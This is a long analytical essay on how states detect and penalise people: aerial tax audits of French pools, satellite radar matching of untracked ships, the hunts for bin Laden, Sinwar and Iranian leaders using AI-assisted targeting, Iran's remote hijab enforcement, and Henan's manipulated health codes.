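The programme has now found nearly 140,000 undeclared pools, and the DGFiP is extending its checks to sheds and verandas, according to Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin*. The French press has reported that the main targets are sheds of 10 to 15 square metres, which could serve as an extra bedroom. SeniorActu's *Abris de jardin non déclarés* notes that this detail comes from a 2023 statement by the tax authority. The extension to buildings began in a third of the departments in 2024, and the last third were due to follow in 2026.

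Sheds are likely to be harder to detect than pools. A 10-square-metre shed covers about 160 pixels, and a grey roof stands out less than blue water. A separate planning tax applies to enclosed structures of more than 5 square metres with a ceiling higher than 1.8 metres, but a picture taken from directly above doesn't show whether a structure is enclosed or how high its ceiling is. In 2023 the DGFiP estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of home extensions might be undeclared, a range so wide that it is difficult to predict what the search will find.

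The whole project costs about €35 million, including work on buildings and on updating the official property maps. Two senators calculated in 2024 that it had already brought in nearly twice the initial investment. The number of land surveyors fell from 1,156 to 816 in the ten years to January 2025, a decline that started before the project, and those who remain have taken on checking its detections. Some fear that maps drawn from aerial photographs will replace their work on the ground. The Assemblée nationale supports the system but says it cannot fully replace surveyors.

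### Matching a radar image with a ship's signal

At sea, the nearest thing to a property register is the automatic identification system (AIS). A ship's AIS transponder broadcasts its identity and position by radio, mainly to prevent collisions, and satellites and coastal stations collect the messages. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared 53 billion of these positions with radar images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. It found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, against 21 to 30 per cent of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers.

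Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A metal ship reflects more strongly than the water around it. The software marks a pixel as a possible ship if

brightness > average of the surrounding sea + *n* × standard deviation of the surrounding sea

The standard deviation measures how much the brightness of the sea varies. If the average is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and *n* is 22, a pixel has to be brighter than 54. Brightness varies more in rough water, so the threshold rises and small boats become harder to find.

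A neural network then discards detections that don't look like ships and estimates the length of the rest. Paolo and colleagues also removed oil platforms, wind turbines and cars. Radar misplaces moving objects, so a car on a coastal motorway can appear more than a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the sea.

Ships also rarely broadcast at the exact moment a satellite passes. To estimate their positions, the researchers adapted a method from *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022). The method uses a ship's last message before the image, its first message after, and the past movements of similar ships to calculate where the ship probably was when the image was taken. The researchers then score each possible pairing of a ship with a detection by multiplying three numbers. In this simplified example, the radar has detected something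 about 80 metres long, and two ships were broadcasting nearby.

| Ship | Likelihood of being at that spot | Chance that radar would detect it | Fit with the estimated length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trawler, 30 metres | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cargo ship, 85 metres | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The trawler is more likely to have been in the right place, but it is much too short, so the software matches the detection to the cargo ship. It accepts the best pairings first, removes them and repeats with the rest. Any detection without a good enough match counts as untracked.

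Paolo and colleagues calculated that about 17 million broadcasting ships should have been visible in their images, then set the minimum matching score so that the software made that many matches. This is a sensible way to get the total right, but individual matches can still be wrong. Such errors have little effect on a map of world fishing, but they matter a great deal to the captain of a mismatched boat.

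An unmatched detection has a position, a time and an approximate length. The software also estimates, with about 90 per cent accuracy, whether it is a fishing vessel, largely from surroundings such as the depth of the water and the distance to port. The software cannot supply a name, a flag or an owner. The French pools are far easier to act on, even though more than 60 per cent of the pool detections are false, compared with at most about 2 per cent of the radar detections.

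### Ships that hide and ships that need not broadcast

The three-quarters of fishing vessels that the Nature study found to be untracked are not necessarily hiding. AIS rules vary by country, vessel size and activity, and many boats do not have to carry it. Others broadcast where satellite reception is poor, which may explain most of the untracked cargo ships and tankers in Asia. Some fishing boats also report to their governments through separate systems whose data are not public, so the authorities responsible for an untracked boat may know it well.

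The use of broadcasting also varies by region. Kroodsma and colleagues found that, among longliners, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, vessels that were not broadcasting accounted for about 35 per cent of activity north of Madagascar, but only 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

To tell which untracked ships are hiding, an investigator first needs to know which ones should be broadcasting. International rules generally require AIS on cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume. A captain may switch AIS off if broadcasting would put the ship in danger. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates tonnage from a radar image, so that software can check whether a ship's transponder should be on before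 searching for a matching AIS signal.

Large oil tankers are the clearest case, because they are far above the limit and Paolo and colleagues' method detects more than 95 per cent of ships over 50 metres long. But a tanker carrying oil in breach of sanctions can broadcast a false position instead of going silent. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) warns that estimating a suspicious vessel's location from its own messages may be misleading, and that researchers should document their matching rules before calling an unmatched radar detection a "dark vessel". A false position can also provide a second clue if satellites cover both places, because one image shows a ship with no matching signal and the other shows empty water at the broadcast position.

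### Fishing in protected areas

Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 used radar to detect fishing vessels in marine protected areas. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Raphael Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in 47 per cent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67 per cent of the detections were untracked. In areas in the strictest management category, 80 per cent were untracked.

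The other study, led by Jennifer Raynor, sounds much more encouraging. It examined 1,380 areas that ban industrial fishing and found nine times fewer fishing vessels per square kilometre than in unprotected coastal waters, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. EurekAlert! reports that only seven of the areas had vessels on more than half of the days observed. However, radar found vessels in 163 areas where AIS showed none.

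These results are compatible, because 80 per cent of a small number of boats is still a small number. The studies differ more on why the boats are absent. Raynor's team found little fishing where it was banned, even though crews had strong incentives to break the rules. Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, argue that location matters more than the level of protection, since governments often protect waters where few people wanted to fish. If they are right, the absence of boats is weak evidence that crews fear getting caught.

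An untracked boat in a protected area may also be there legally. Most protected areas allow fishing, and in the European Union 80 per cent do not prohibit industrial activities. An untracked EU fishing vessel longer than 15 metres is more likely to be breaking the rules, because the EU requires it to use AIS. Seguin and Mouillot found untracked vessels in the protected areas of EU countries too, though poor AIS reception could account for some of them.

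### Reaching a ship

Neither Paolo and colleagues nor Seguin and Mouillot count how many detections led to a patrol, a boarding or a fine, so their work can't show how often an untracked vessel faces a consequence. A single detection probably seldom leads directly to one, given the practical difficulties. During the Nature study, the two satellites covered the world's coastal waters about once every six days. Even if a coastguard received an image three hours after it was taken, a boat travelling at 10 knots could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 9,700 square kilometres. A patrol ship or plane would have to search that area and get close enough to read the name on the hull.

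Repeated detections are more useful than single ones because they can reveal patterns. Paolo and colleagues found that untracked fishing off the west coast of North Korea peaked each May, when China suspends fishing in its own waters. They also detected an average of more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. A coastguard with only a few ships could use such patterns to decide where and when to send them.

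Investigators can sometimes identify an untracked ship without sending a patrol. If a known vessel stops broadcasting for two days, and radar detects a vessel of the right length within reach of its last position, the two are plausibly the same ship. The ship must eventually return to port, where inspectors can wait for it. A government could then fine the registered owner, much as the DGFiP bills the owner of a pool, or refuse the ship entry. This works less well when a shell company owns the ship or the country that registered it is uninterested.

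Force may still be necessary after a ship has been identified. In December 2025, American forces seized the oil tanker *Skipper* off the coast of Venezuela. The ship had reportedly been broadcasting a false position. The United States had already sanctioned it, but armed men had to descend from helicopters to take control of it.

### Work that leaves nothing to photograph

Both methods depend on objects that are large and stay in view. The satellite radar misses most vessels shorter than 15 metres, especially those made of wood or fibreglass, so it leaves out most small-scale fishing. France's aerial photographs are much sharper, but they show a street at only one moment every three years. A market trader would be two or three pixels wide. Her umbrella might be visible, but it would look the same whether or not she had a licence, and she would have left by the time anyone examined the picture.

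Sharper and more frequent images could help a city find unlicensed stalls. They would do little to reveal a cleaner or nanny who works for cash, because she works indoors and the house looks the same from above whether or not the family has declared her. A photograph of a new swimming pool can lead the tax office to the owner, but it doesn't show which labourers dug it or how the owner paid them.

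## Leaders who gave up phones: bin Laden, Sinwar and Iran's commanders

The United States and Israel have spent years and very large sums looking for a few particular men. A tax office has little reason to search like this for one labourer who works for cash, because finding him would cost more than he owes. Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, and Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, gave up phones and went into hiding. Many of Iran's commanders also gave up phones but kept their offices, drivers and bodyguards. The pursuers already knew all these men's names and faces, but it was difficult to find out where they were and strike before they left.

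### Bin Laden's courier

Bin Laden escaped from Afghanistan in late 2001 and relied on couriers to carry his letters. Prisoners and other sources told the CIA about one of them, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, but that was an alias. The agency needed until about 2007 to connect it with a real man, Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed. Two senior al-Qaeda prisoners helped without meaning to. One played down the courier's importance and the other denied knowing him, although another prisoner had described him as close to bin Laden, so analysts suspected that they were protecting him. (The CIA and the US Senate's intelligence committee later disagreed about how much of the useful information came from prisoners the agency had tortured.)

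The Americans knew Ahmed's real name but not where he lived. According to US officials, he put the battery in his phone only after driving about 90 minutes from home. But in 2010 he spoke to an old friend whose calls the Americans were monitoring, and hinted that he was working with his former associates again. That summer, Pakistanis working for the CIA found him near Peshawar, driving a white Suzuki with a picture of a rhinoceros on its spare-wheel cover. By August they had followed the car to a walled compound in Abbottabad, close to Pakistan's military academy.

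US officials valued the compound at about $1 million, although local estate agents gave a much lower figure. It had no telephone line or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish. Millions of other Pakistani homes had no telephone or internet either, so searching for unconnected houses would have been hopeless. The missing connections became suspicious only because the house was expensive and a known courier lived there.

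The CIA watched the compound for about eight months, partly from a rented house nearby, without getting a picture of bin Laden's face. Images from above showed a tall man walking in circles in the courtyard, but analysts could not estimate his height precisely enough to identify him. The agency also recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a vaccination campaign, hoping to collect DNA from the children in the compound, apparently without success.

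Analysts who studied this evidence put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 40 to 95 per cent. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60 per cent. He told President Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist, had been stronger. Obama treated the odds as roughly even. Further argument was unlikely to bring the estimates together, because nobody had the clear view of bin Laden that would have settled the matter.

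Recognition software might narrow such a range today. Al-Qaeda had released videos of bin Laden walking, so a program like FarSight would have had his recorded gait for comparison. But satellite pictures mainly show the top of a person's head, and FarSight's tests did not include them.

Obama considered bombing the compound, but that might have made it impossible to confirm who had died. On 2 May 2011 he instead sent about two dozen Navy SEALs by helicopter. They killed bin Laden, Ahmed and three other people in about 40 minutes, and DNA tests confirmed bin Laden's identity. The search had taken almost ten years, and bin Laden had lived in Abbottabad for more than five of them.

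Computers stored and searched intercepted calls, but people made each connection between the alias and the house, so the hunt for bin Laden is a useful baseline from before modern AI. Ahmed's widow told Pakistan's official inquiry about a much earlier chance to catch him, when a policeman in the Swat valley stopped their car for speeding while bin Laden was in it. She said her husband quickly settled the matter and drove on.

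### Sinwar's notes and an unplanned gunfight

Sinwar planned Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack on Israel and then hid in the tunnels under Gaza. Unnamed US officials said he sometimes used phones in the first weeks of the war, and that American and Israeli agencies heard some of the calls but could not pinpoint him. He then switched to handwritten notes passed along a chain of couriers. Arab mediators in the ceasefire talks said his answers could take days.

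Israel's domestic security service set up a special unit to find Sinwar, and the United States supplied intelligence and ground-penetrating radar. The radar sends pulses into the soil and records echoes from any change in the material, such as the roof of a tunnel. It usually works only to a depth of some metres, and it can detect a tunnel but not show who is inside. On 31 January 2024 Israeli commandos raided a tunnel complex in Khan Younis where they expected to find him. He had left a few days earlier, abandoning documents and stacks of Israeli shekels worth about $1 million.

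Israel used AI widely in Gaza, including against individual commanders. Unnamed Israeli and American officials said an audio tool had estimated the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls in October 2023. The air strike that followed killed him and, by outside counts, more than 100 civilians. Sinwar communicated through notes, so a tool like that had no voice to analyse. Israel had offered $400,000 for information about Sinwar, but did not credit an informer or an AI system with leading troops to him.

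On 16 October 2024 soldiers from a unit that trains squad commanders saw three men moving between damaged buildings in Rafah, in southern Gaza. After an exchange of fire, one of the men went into a house alone. A small drone flew in and filmed him sitting in an armchair, covered in dust, with a scarf around his face. He threw a stick at it. A tank then fired at the building. The soldiers did not know who he was until they searched the ruins the next day and noticed that he looked like Sinwar. Dental records and fingerprints from his 22 years in Israeli prisons confirmed his identity.

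The army had therefore detected Sinwar and acted before identifying him. The encounter was partly luck, but Israel had made it more likely by filling a small territory with troops and destroying tunnels. If he had a 1 per cent chance of meeting a patrol each day he moved above ground (an invented figure), he would have had only an even chance of avoiding one for 69 such days. Bin Laden also met an officer by chance, but he was a policeman enforcing a speed limit, while the soldiers in Rafah were ready to shoot at any man they took for a fighter.

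### The phones of Iran's bodyguards

Israel opened its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 by killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists and senior military officials within minutes. Many of the targets avoided phones. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link* reports that Israel tracked them through their guards and drivers, some of whom posted on social media. The article is based on interviews with Iranian and Israeli officials, mostly unnamed, but Sasan Karimi, a former Iranian vice-presidential official, said openly that Israel had traced most of the targets this way.

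A commander who gives up his phone can still be tracked through his driver's phone once the pursuers learn which driver works for him. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had made such tracking easier by ordering larger teams of bodyguards after earlier assassinations. An Israeli defence official called the large teams a weakness that Israel had "imposed on them".

Arithmetic supports the official's point. Suppose Iran bans its guards from carrying phones and each guard has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the ban on a given day. If a leader has ten guards, the chance that at least one is carrying a phone is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If ten leaders meet and each brings five guards, the chance is 92 per cent.

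Iran had extended its phone ban to guards only after the first wave of killings. On 16 June the president, ministers and commanders arrived in separate cars, without phones, at a bunker about 30 metres under a mountainside in western Tehran. Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the entrances and exits, killing several guards outside, but everyone in the bunker survived. Iranian officials concluded that someone in the security teams had brought a phone.

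*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary instead attribute the discovery of the meeting to hacked street cameras. Both explanations could be true if Israel combined the evidence. The accounts of how General Amir Ali Hajizadeh died are harder to reconcile. The New York Times says that Israeli warplanes hit the bunker where he was sheltering. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) cites a former senior Israeli officer who said that Israel adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh moved from an office to a nearby apartment. The conflict suggests that anonymous officials can be wrong even about which building he was in.

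### Tehran's cameras and the strike on Khamenei

Israeli missiles killed Khamenei at his compound in central Tehran on 28 February 2026, at the start of the joint attack with the United States. In *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, two unnamed people said Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the pictures to servers in Israel. One camera near the compound showed where bodyguards and drivers parked their own cars. Algorithms then added the guards' addresses, working hours, routes to work and, most importantly, whom they usually protected.

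The car of a leader's guard can reveal where the leader is, even if the leader never appears on camera. In an invented example, analysts have recordings from 100 mornings and already know, from news footage or a spy, where the leader was each morning.

| | Guards' cars at the compound | Guards' cars elsewhere | Total mornings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader at the compound | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Leader elsewhere | 2 | 78 | 80 |
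| Total mornings | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Without the cameras, an analyst would give the leader a 20 per cent chance of being at the compound on any morning. When the guards' cars are there, the chance rises to 90 per cent (18 out of 20). This is pattern-of-life analysis, and it works only if the guards keep to their routine and somebody knew where the leader was on those earlier mornings. Even then it is wrong one time in ten, which makes it a poor basis for starting a war.

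The Irish Times describes the cameras as one of hundreds of intelligence sources and says that the CIA had a human source with something "more concrete" about the meeting that morning. Israeli military doctrine also requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm a target's location before an attack. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the allies had planned to attack on Friday night but waited until Saturday because the CIA had learned that Khamenei and other leaders would be at the compound.

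The claim about the cameras is plausible but rests mainly on anonymous sources. Kang and Mednick also spoke to two unnamed people, an intelligence official and someone briefed on the operation, but the Financial Times may have interviewed one or both of them too. The better evidence predates the strike. Exiles leaked footage from Tehran's Evin prison in 2021, another group said in 2022 that it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and in September 2025 a senior Iranian lawmaker said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at Tehran's intersections. This evidence shows Israel could have used the cameras, but not how much they contributed to the strike.

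Both sides also have reasons to emphasise technology. President Trump wrote that Khamenei could not avoid America's "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. Crediting technology can help protect a spy who is still in place. After the June war, the new head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the country's leaders, said that Israel got most of its intelligence through technology. That was less embarrassing than admitting that officials had betrayed their colleagues. But Iran had quietly detained dozens of people in the military, intelligence services and government on suspicion of spying.

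### What AI and informers contributed in Iran

Israeli sources describe AI mainly as a way to search and combine material collected by other methods. In *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, Shalev and Diamond (2026) quote one source who called the system a "target production machine". It took in camera pictures, intercepted messages, satellite images and spies' reports, and produced a location as a 14-digit grid coordinate. A team checked its recommendations. Unnamed officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer describe a new classified AI platform that searches for clues to leaders' movements in sources including hacked payment systems and the central hubs that Iran uses to shut down the internet. Those hubs also carry the messages of leaders' guards and relatives.

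The Irish Times also reports that Israel used social network analysis, which treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. For example, a low-ranking secretary might speak every day to five generals who rarely speak to one another. He would look unimportant on an organisation chart but would be at the centre of a map of contacts. Following him might reveal a meeting that none of the generals had mentioned on a phone.

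Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI lets Israel use data that it could always obtain but could not previously process. This could explain why an extra camera feed is more useful to Israel now than it was ten years ago. None of the officials gave an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the software pointed to the wrong place. In early March Israel destroyed a building in Qom when it expected dozens of clerics to meet there to choose Khamenei's successor, but they were meeting online. An Israeli defence official said afterwards that the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

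Banning guards' phones reduced what Israel could learn, but only for a time. One official said that guards check their phones as soon as their shift ends. A phone that goes silent near the same street every morning and comes back eight hours later still reveals where and when its owner works.

Khamenei's case gives a rough comparison between hiding and not hiding. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said there was no opportunity to kill him in June 2025, when he had probably gone into a bunker and stopped communicating. In February 2026 he was above ground in his residence, although one person told the Financial Times that he had two bunkers Israel's bombs could not reach. Bunkers may not fully explain his survival in June, because officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the allies had discussed striking him and his advisers before that war but gave priority to Iran's nuclear programme.

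### The successor's handwritten letters

Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived the strike, badly wounded, and succeeded him. Six months later, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* that Iranians had still not seen or heard him. ANI's *Mojtaba Khamenei commands Iran via secret "human chain" of handwritten letters* summarises a New York Times account, based on information from an Iranian official, of how he is said to govern. Aides seal handwritten messages in envelopes, and couriers carry them by car and motorcycle along highways and country roads. His replies come back the same way. Senior commanders don't visit him, because Israel might follow them.

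These precautions address the mistakes that exposed his father's circle, but they make it harder for him to govern. US officials told CBS News that everything he reads is out of date and that his answers arrive late, which slowed peace negotiations (Outlook India, *Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei In Hiding; Slows US-Iran Deal Negotiations*). On 5 December 2026 Iran's foreign minister said he had not met Mojtaba Khamenei since the war began (Magid, *Iranian FM Araghchi says he still hasn’t met with Khamenei*).

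He also still depends on other people. He needs couriers, and the Iranian official said that doctors surround him. Rami Igra, a former head of a Mossad division, expects that Israel could find him only through an agent in contact with him, according to a Times of London article retold by Ynet. The same article says that the two countries' intelligence agencies must rely on human sources because he has not touched a phone or laptop for more than 150 days. If so, the AI platform that helped to track his father has very little data to use, unless a courier or doctor carries a phone.

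Still, his apparent survival for nine months is weak evidence that hiding works. Some intelligence officials suspect he died in February or soon after. Israel and the United States may also know more than they admit, or may have decided not to kill him. A former senior American official told The Times that they had probably eliminated enough Iranian leaders.

### The cost of one target

The cost of each killing is hard to estimate because none of the governments has published a full account, but the time and staff involved give some idea of the effort. Israel tracked Iran's senior nuclear scientists from the end of 2022. Over about six months before the June war, a team narrowed 400 names to 100, using an archive that Mossad had stolen in 2018. By Iran's count, Israel killed 13 of the scientists. Israel planned to hit 20 to 25 people, including military commanders, in the opening strike because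 it expected the survivors to be much harder to find.

By late March 2026 the pace of killings was far higher. The Israeli military counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed in a month, or about eight a day. Israel had already done much of the work. Once it had hacked a city's cameras to find one commander, it could use them to look for the next, and AI made it easier to search the recordings again. The pace also required fighter jets and drones constantly over Iran, whose air defences Israel had crippled.

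A government that wanted to reach 100,000 people who live as Dana does would need about 34 years at eight a day. If it used physical surveillance instead, with the five watchers per target that Minxin Pei describes in China, it would need 500,000 watchers.

Dana would be harder to track than a commander in some ways. She has no guards or drivers, and no one would gain much from a spy in her circle. But the traders who pay her to carry messages know roughly when she comes, and most of them have phones. If software could learn from those phones which traders she served, it could predict her round without detecting her. A trader might also inform on her for a small reward, while al-Qaeda's inner circle did not give up bin Laden for $25 million.

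She would also be much easier to arrest, because she can't run her business from a bunker and her own government doesn't need aircraft or a secret raid to reach her. Much of the effort in the hunts for leaders went into operating in hostile territory.

Armies can also approve targets faster by checking each one less thoroughly. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Frequently changing phones or addresses could count against someone. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. At those rates, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would be mistakes. Israel's military denied using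 AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts.

A list of that kind works best on people who leave traces, and somebody still has to carry out each strike or arrest. In Xinjiang, officials using simpler software than Israel's confined more than 2,300 people a day in four prefectures. At that rate, confining 100,000 people would take about six weeks. The officials could do this because police were close by and most of the people they wanted were at home.

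## Penalties without contact: Iran's dress code and Henan's health codes

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public, and for years the morality police enforced it by stopping them in the street. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. Security forces killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. The authorities have since relied more on penalties that don't require officers to confront women in public. Officials in China's Henan province had used a similar method three months before Amini's death, when they kept bank customers away from a protest by changing the colour of the health codes on their phones.

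### From a number plate to a text message

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes Nazer, a mobile app available through the Iranian police's official website. Police officers can use it, and so can members of the public whom the authorities have vetted. It handles a report in these steps:

| Step | Who or what does it |
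| --- | --- |
| Notice a woman with uncovered hair in a vehicle | A vetted user or a police officer |
| Enter the number plate, place, date and time | The same person |
| Flag the vehicle to the police | Software |
| Text a warning to the registered owner | Software |
| Impound the vehicle if the owner ignores the warning | Police officers |

Informants detect violations of the dress code. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the mission, told UN News (2025) that ordinary citizens can use the app to complain about a woman who has just passed by. The automated steps need no AI, because software can find a car's owner by looking up the plate in a register. The police still have to go and seize the car.

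The text goes out in real time, apparently before anyone has checked the report. It goes to the vehicle's owner, who may not be the woman the informant saw. If she had borrowed her brother's car, he would get the warning and might tell her to cover her hair next time. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. A taxi driver who could lose his car has a strong reason to make sure his passengers cover their hair.

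### Cameras, drones and a university gate

Investigators also believe that cameras on major roads are used to search for uncovered women, according to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. In principle, a camera could replace the informant if one program read the number plate and another, a classifier trained on labelled pictures of covered and uncovered heads, decided whether a woman's hair was showing. It is unclear how far Iran has automated this.

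In April 2024 the Iranian authorities used drones to monitor women's dress in Tehran and southern Iran. A drone can film a woman with her head uncovered, but if she is on foot, the authorities can't identify her by a number plate. To penalise her remotely, they would need a clear picture of her face and a named photograph to compare it with.

That same month, the authorities reportedly installed face recognition software at the entrance to Tehran's Amirkabir University of Technology to monitor women students. A university already has photographs of its students, everyone passes through the gate, and there are few possible matches. It can also discipline a student without sending anyone to look for her.

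These methods supplemented arrests. A human rights organisation counted at least 618 women arrested in 2024 under a nationwide police campaign called the Noor plan. In the second half of that year, courts increasingly summoned women on evidence such as "pictures submitted by the police". They fined most of the women they sentenced, but sentenced others to flogging, which has to be carried out in person. At least one woman lost her bank account, a penalty some Starlink users later faced.

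Parliament wanted to go much further, with a proposed law that included fines of up to $12,000 and prison terms of up to ten years. *The Islamic Republic of Iran's Chastity and Hijab Law* (Kahalzadeh, 2024) describes it as an attempt to secure obedience by putting financial pressure on households. The Supreme National Security Council halted the law in December 2024, a day after it was due to take effect.

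### Warnings that many women ignored

The mission's next report, *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), found that the law was still awaiting the president's signature but that women in at least three provinces continued to receive warning texts. Officials said they had issued more than 97,500 public warnings over the Iranian New Year holiday in 2025. Police also impounded some cars, but without a count, outsiders can't tell how often police carried out the threat.

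The threat weakens as more people ignore it. Suppose the police can impound 500 cars a day. If 5,000 drivers a day ignore the warnings, each has a 10 per cent chance of losing her car. If 50,000 do, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Software can send ten times as many texts at almost no extra cost, but it doesn't increase the number of cars the police can impound.

In October 2025 a Tehran official announced a force of 80,000 trained volunteers to monitor women in public. If all of them worked in the capital, a city of about nine million, there would be one for roughly every 56 women and girls. That is close to the ratio of visiting officials to Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. The Iranian figure may be mostly propaganda, since women defied the dress code more openly over the following year.

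By June 2026 patrols had largely disappeared from Tehran's streets, according to RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*, although enforcement continued in many government offices. The Times of Israel's *Iran hesitant to enforce mandatory headscarf law*, an Associated Press report from September, describes women sitting outside cafes in crop tops. Three women in Tehran said security forces at checkpoints had not commented on their uncovered hair. Members of the Basij, the volunteer force that enforces morality rules, are often at these checkpoints.

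A guard at a checkpoint can see a woman's hair, ask for her identity card and detain her on the spot. Better cameras would add nothing, because the authorities have already detected and located her and could easily identify her, but have chosen not to act. Pouran Nazemi, an activist and former political prisoner, said the authorities were afraid of protests. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said wartime conditions prevented officials from dealing with the matter as they should.

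Iran is a poor test of whether remote penalties work in general. Women had begun to defy the rules before the texts became common, and Infobae's *La Justicia de Teherán restringe más las libertades* (2026) reports that in late 2024 the government announced it was not applying its penalties for going unveiled. But Iran's experience supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that deterrence is partly a bluff, since a driver who has ignored several texts and kept her car has reason to doubt the threat in the next one.

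The easing may not last. In August 2026 the authorities set up a "moral security" court in Tehran, and BBC Persian reported that the morality police had reappeared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. In November the authorities arrested several people in central Tehran for "promoting the abandonment of the hijab". A 57-year-old woman told the news agency AFP that she still covers her hair where she sees others doing so, in case someone stops her (The Times of Israel's *Iranian women defy restrictions to embrace clothing freedom*).

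### Punishing the cafe instead of the customer

The authorities have had more success with businesses. A cafe has a fixed address, a licence and an owner who loses money every day it is shut, so it is easier to punish than a customer who walks away. The authorities closed at least 50 cafes, restaurants and other establishments between June and October 2025 for serving unveiled women, according to the mission. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran’s New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025) found that closures and prosecutions were increasing, particularly in smaller cities and towns.

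The penalties continued in 2026. Karimi and Lister report in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* that the authorities closed at least seven cafes and restaurants in Tehran on 19 July, and ten cafes in the eastern province of South Khorasan. Nasser, whose cafe the authorities shut, complained to the German broadcaster DW that the government expected him to turn away women who walked freely in the street outside. He thought the headscarf was only an excuse for closing the cafe.

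In late October Tehran's prosecutor, Ali Salehi, said that 28 state bodies had legal duties in the matter and threatened to prosecute both offenders and any official who had licensed an offending event or venue, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition. An official who fears prosecution may refuse a cafe its licence, and a cafe owner who fears losing a licence may turn away a woman who breaks the dress code, without anyone from the government speaking to her.

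Women have also reported on social media that clinics and banks turned them away, according to Fakti's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads*, a reprinted DW article. In it, Said Paivandi, a professor at the University of Lorraine, says enforcement could fall to bank employees, receptionists and shopkeepers. They would enforce the rules unevenly. One woman told the Associated Press that she had recently visited a government office without a scarf.

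### How Henan's codes turned red

In spring 2022 several small banks in Henan froze their customers' deposits, and some customers planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Like everyone in China at the time, they needed a health code, a coloured QR code on their phones that showed their Covid-19 risk. A green code let them travel and enter public places. A red code was supposed to mean that they had the virus or had been close to someone who did.

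Wu Jian, an IT worker, was at home in Wuhan in mid-June, preparing to go to Henan, when he found that his health code had turned red, which barred him from travelling, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Frozen bank accounts and unfinished homes*. Other customers reached Zhengzhou with green codes, which turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station, Chang and Luo (2022) report in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*. The political scientist Patricia Thornton writes that the change prevented them from leaving the station.

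The city's disciplinary authorities later found that 1,317 customers had received red codes. According to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*, 446 of the codes, about a third, turned red when people scanned the code for a particular site. The city punished the two senior officials who had made the decision, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, and the three other people who had carried it out.

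Five people could restrict 1,317 customers because the names were already in databases, and changing that many records takes little more work than changing one. At the five watchers per target that Minxin Pei describes, watching all the customers would have taken 6,585 people.

But a red code stopped people only because staff checked codes at stations, shops and restaurants. A photograph in the Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* shows some of them inspecting passengers' phones at a Zhengzhou railway station that May. China had posted these staff to control an epidemic, so the five officials could use their labour without paying for it. After the government dropped most code checks in December 2022, the same red code would have stopped almost nobody.

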